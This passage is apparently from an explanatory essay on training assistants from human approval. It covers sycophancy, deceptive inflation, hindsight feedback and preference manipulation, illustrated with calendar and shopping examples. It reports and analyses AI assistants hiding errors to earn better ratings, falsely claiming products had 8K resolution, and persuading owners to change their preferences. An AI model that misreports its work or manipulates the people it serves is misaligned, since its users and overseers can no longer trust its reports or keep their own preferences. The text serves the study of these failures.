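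Pushback is a kind of complaint. If it contains new facts, the assistant should reconsider, but a reply like "No, she's definitely in the wrong", with no new facts, is mostly evidence about what the user would like to hear. An assistant trained to avoid displeasure would treat both the same way.

Anthropic used the patterns it found to write practice conversations about relationships for its next models. It then gave those models the start of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 and also improved in other areas. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new data, because other things changed between the models. It also used one of its own models as the grader.

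### What the evaluator can't see

Flattery works even on people who have all the facts, but many evaluators see an assistant's report without seeing everything it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed how this missing information affects *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and their choices determine the reward.

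Their evaluator follows the same logistic formula as the calendar's owner, except that the evaluator sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever outcome seems better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes people see everything, so it rewards what looks best to them.

Suppose the assistant sends twelve colleagues a new time for the budget meeting. Nine times in ten this works, the owner sees a confirmation, and the result is worth 1. One time in ten some of the messages fail. If the owner sees the error, they can phone round and limit the loss to 4. If the assistant suppresses errors, the loss is 5. The owner then sees no message at all and thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant hasn't tried yet, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance of a hidden failure. To the owner, the silence therefore seems worth −0.5. The two policies compare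 as follows:

$$\text{show errors: } 0.9 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$$

$$\text{hide errors, in fact: } 0.9 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$$

$$\text{hide errors, as it looks: } 0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

Training an assistant on its owner's ratings will favour hiding errors, even though showing them is better. The incentive to hide them disappears only if the owner thinks that an assistant that reports no errors is hiding a failure at least 80% of the time.

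Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the assistant looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the assistant stops the evaluator from underestimating it but does worse work as a result. Their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A calendar assistant could do the same by sending a page of explanation every time it moves an event.

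Suppose the policy with the best ratings is not the policy that is actually best. In the broad class of cases where what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, the top-rated policy provably must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with the best one. An owner can reduce one of these problems by being more suspicious of silence, but this makes the other more likely.

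### Feedback after the outcome

If people misjudge an action because they can't foresee its results, one remedy is to ask them after they have seen the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. The assistant knows the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer has to rely on its description. The customer buys one product or none. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer needs scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who pays \$1,000 when \$800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

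One version of the assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated what followed the purchase, such as the customer discovering that the television wasn't 8K. Language models also played the customers in training, which used 10,000 comparisons for each task. The researchers evaluated the assistants on 1,200 further examples.

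With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value of purchases fell below zero, meaning customers would have been better off on average buying nothing. If suitable purchases scored 0.9 on average, nearly half of all purchases would have to be unsuitable for the average to fall below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The version trained with hindsight told the truth, and the average value of its customers' purchases rose above zero. Human participants also got more value from their choices and were more satisfied with this version than with the first. In restaurant recommendations and course advice, immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and reduced true value.

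Liang and colleagues argue that errors in simulated outcomes matter less than they seem to. The simulator can work without seeing what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating. Exaggerating can improve immediate ratings because it raises the customer's expectations, which those ratings depend on.

Hindsight helps only if the outcome reveals the fault. Users will notice a television's poor resolution once they watch it, but they may never find out what a declined invitation would have led to. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, users who took risky advice rated the assistant afterwards, and rated it highly because they had enjoyed themselves. Asking them later would have helped only if the harm had appeared by then. Asking later also doesn't help if the assistant has changed the standard by which the user judges the outcome.

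### Which preference should count?

Rewarding an assistant for approval gives it a reason to change people's preferences, whereas ordinary preference drift happens whatever the assistant does. Williams and colleagues, citing Carroll and others (2024), list malleable preferences among the human weaknesses that such training may exploit. If an owner approves of a change only because the assistant persuaded them to, the designer has to decide whether the earlier or the later preference counts.

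Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, provide a simple model of how such a shift happens. A user's opinion $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Each time the user accepts a recommendation $u$, the new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion, the latest opinion and the recommendation:

$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u$$

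Let −1 mean that a calendar owner firmly wants meetings to stay where they are, and 1 mean that the owner firmly wants clear mornings. The owner starts at −1, and the assistant keeps recommending clear mornings, so $u = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the owner's opinion moves to 0 after one recommendation, then to 0.2 and 0.24, and settles at 0.25.

Judged by the owner's original preference, each of the ten clear mornings is worth −1, so the assistant has done harm. This standard removes any incentive to change the owner's preferences, and Mollabagher and Naghizadeh adopt a version of it by subtracting from the user's welfare the distance their opinion has moved from the original. But it also treats learning as harm, because an owner who tried clear mornings and discovered that they wrote better would still count as worse off.

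If we judge the same ten mornings by the owner's final preference, each scores 0.25. This standard allows for learning, but it also rewards an assistant for making the owner easy to satisfy. Judging each move by the preference the owner has at the time gives an average of about 0.09. This has nearly the same flaw, because the early objections count for less the longer the new preference lasts.

A designer could instead ask what the owner would have wanted without the assistant. This accounts for changes in preference that would have happened anyway, but nobody can observe what the owner would have wanted in that case. Switching the assistant off for a month might give some idea. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model assumes that users who stop accepting recommendations drift back to their original opinion, but a real owner might keep a habit that the assistant had talked them into, or one that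 they were glad to have acquired.

The most attractive standard may be whether the owner would endorse a change in their preferences if they understood how it came about. That would distinguish discovering the value of a quiet morning from giving in to pressure. But the owner's reflection can also be influenced, especially if they reflect in conversation with the assistant. Requiring the earlier and later preferences to agree before the assistant acts would be safer, but it would rule out help that the owner has to try before appreciating. Williams and colleagues, again citing Carroll and others, doubt that any proposed solution to this kind of influence is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

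### How far does uncertainty help?

An assistant avoids several of these problems if it remains uncertain about the owner's preference and treats approval only as evidence about it. It gains little from pressuring the owner to say yes, because a yes obtained that way barely changes its estimate. It has no reason to prefer actions the owner won't notice, since their drawbacks still count when nobody complains. It also has a reason to let the owner stop it, as in the off-switch game.

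This works only if the assistant knows how the owner arrives at their answers. In four small software-installation tests, Lang and colleagues compared standard training with a version that correctly modelled what the evaluator could and couldn't see. The standard version never found the best policy. The corrected version found it three times, though they attributed one of these successes to luck.

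Even a correct model can leave the owner's preferences uncertain. When the invitations go through, the owner sees the same confirmation whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so no number of ratings can show how much the owner objects to switching them off. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for methods that act cautiously when this kind of uncertainty remains.

Uncertainty offers the least protection when the assistant can change the preference it is uncertain about. An assistant might be 40% sure that its owner welcomes same-day moves, with the same gains and losses as before and a burden of 0.2 for asking. Acting is then worth −2, holding back 0 and asking 0.2. If a few weeks of persuasion would make it 90% likely that the owner welcomes the moves, acting would be worth 0.5 when judged by the later preference. The assistant therefore does better by persuading than by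 asking, and it would also be right about what the owner then wants.

Judged by the original preference, those moves are still worth −2. An assistant could therefore be uncertain about which preference counts, as well as about what the preference is. If it gives the later preference a weight of $w$ and the original one a weight of $1-w$, persuasion beats asking only when

$$0.5w - 2(1-w) > 0.2$$

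which requires $w$ to be above 0.88. An assistant with serious doubts about which preference counts would ask. But someone has to choose the weight, and the owner's approvals can't settle it, because an owner whom the assistant has successfully persuaded will approve of the result.
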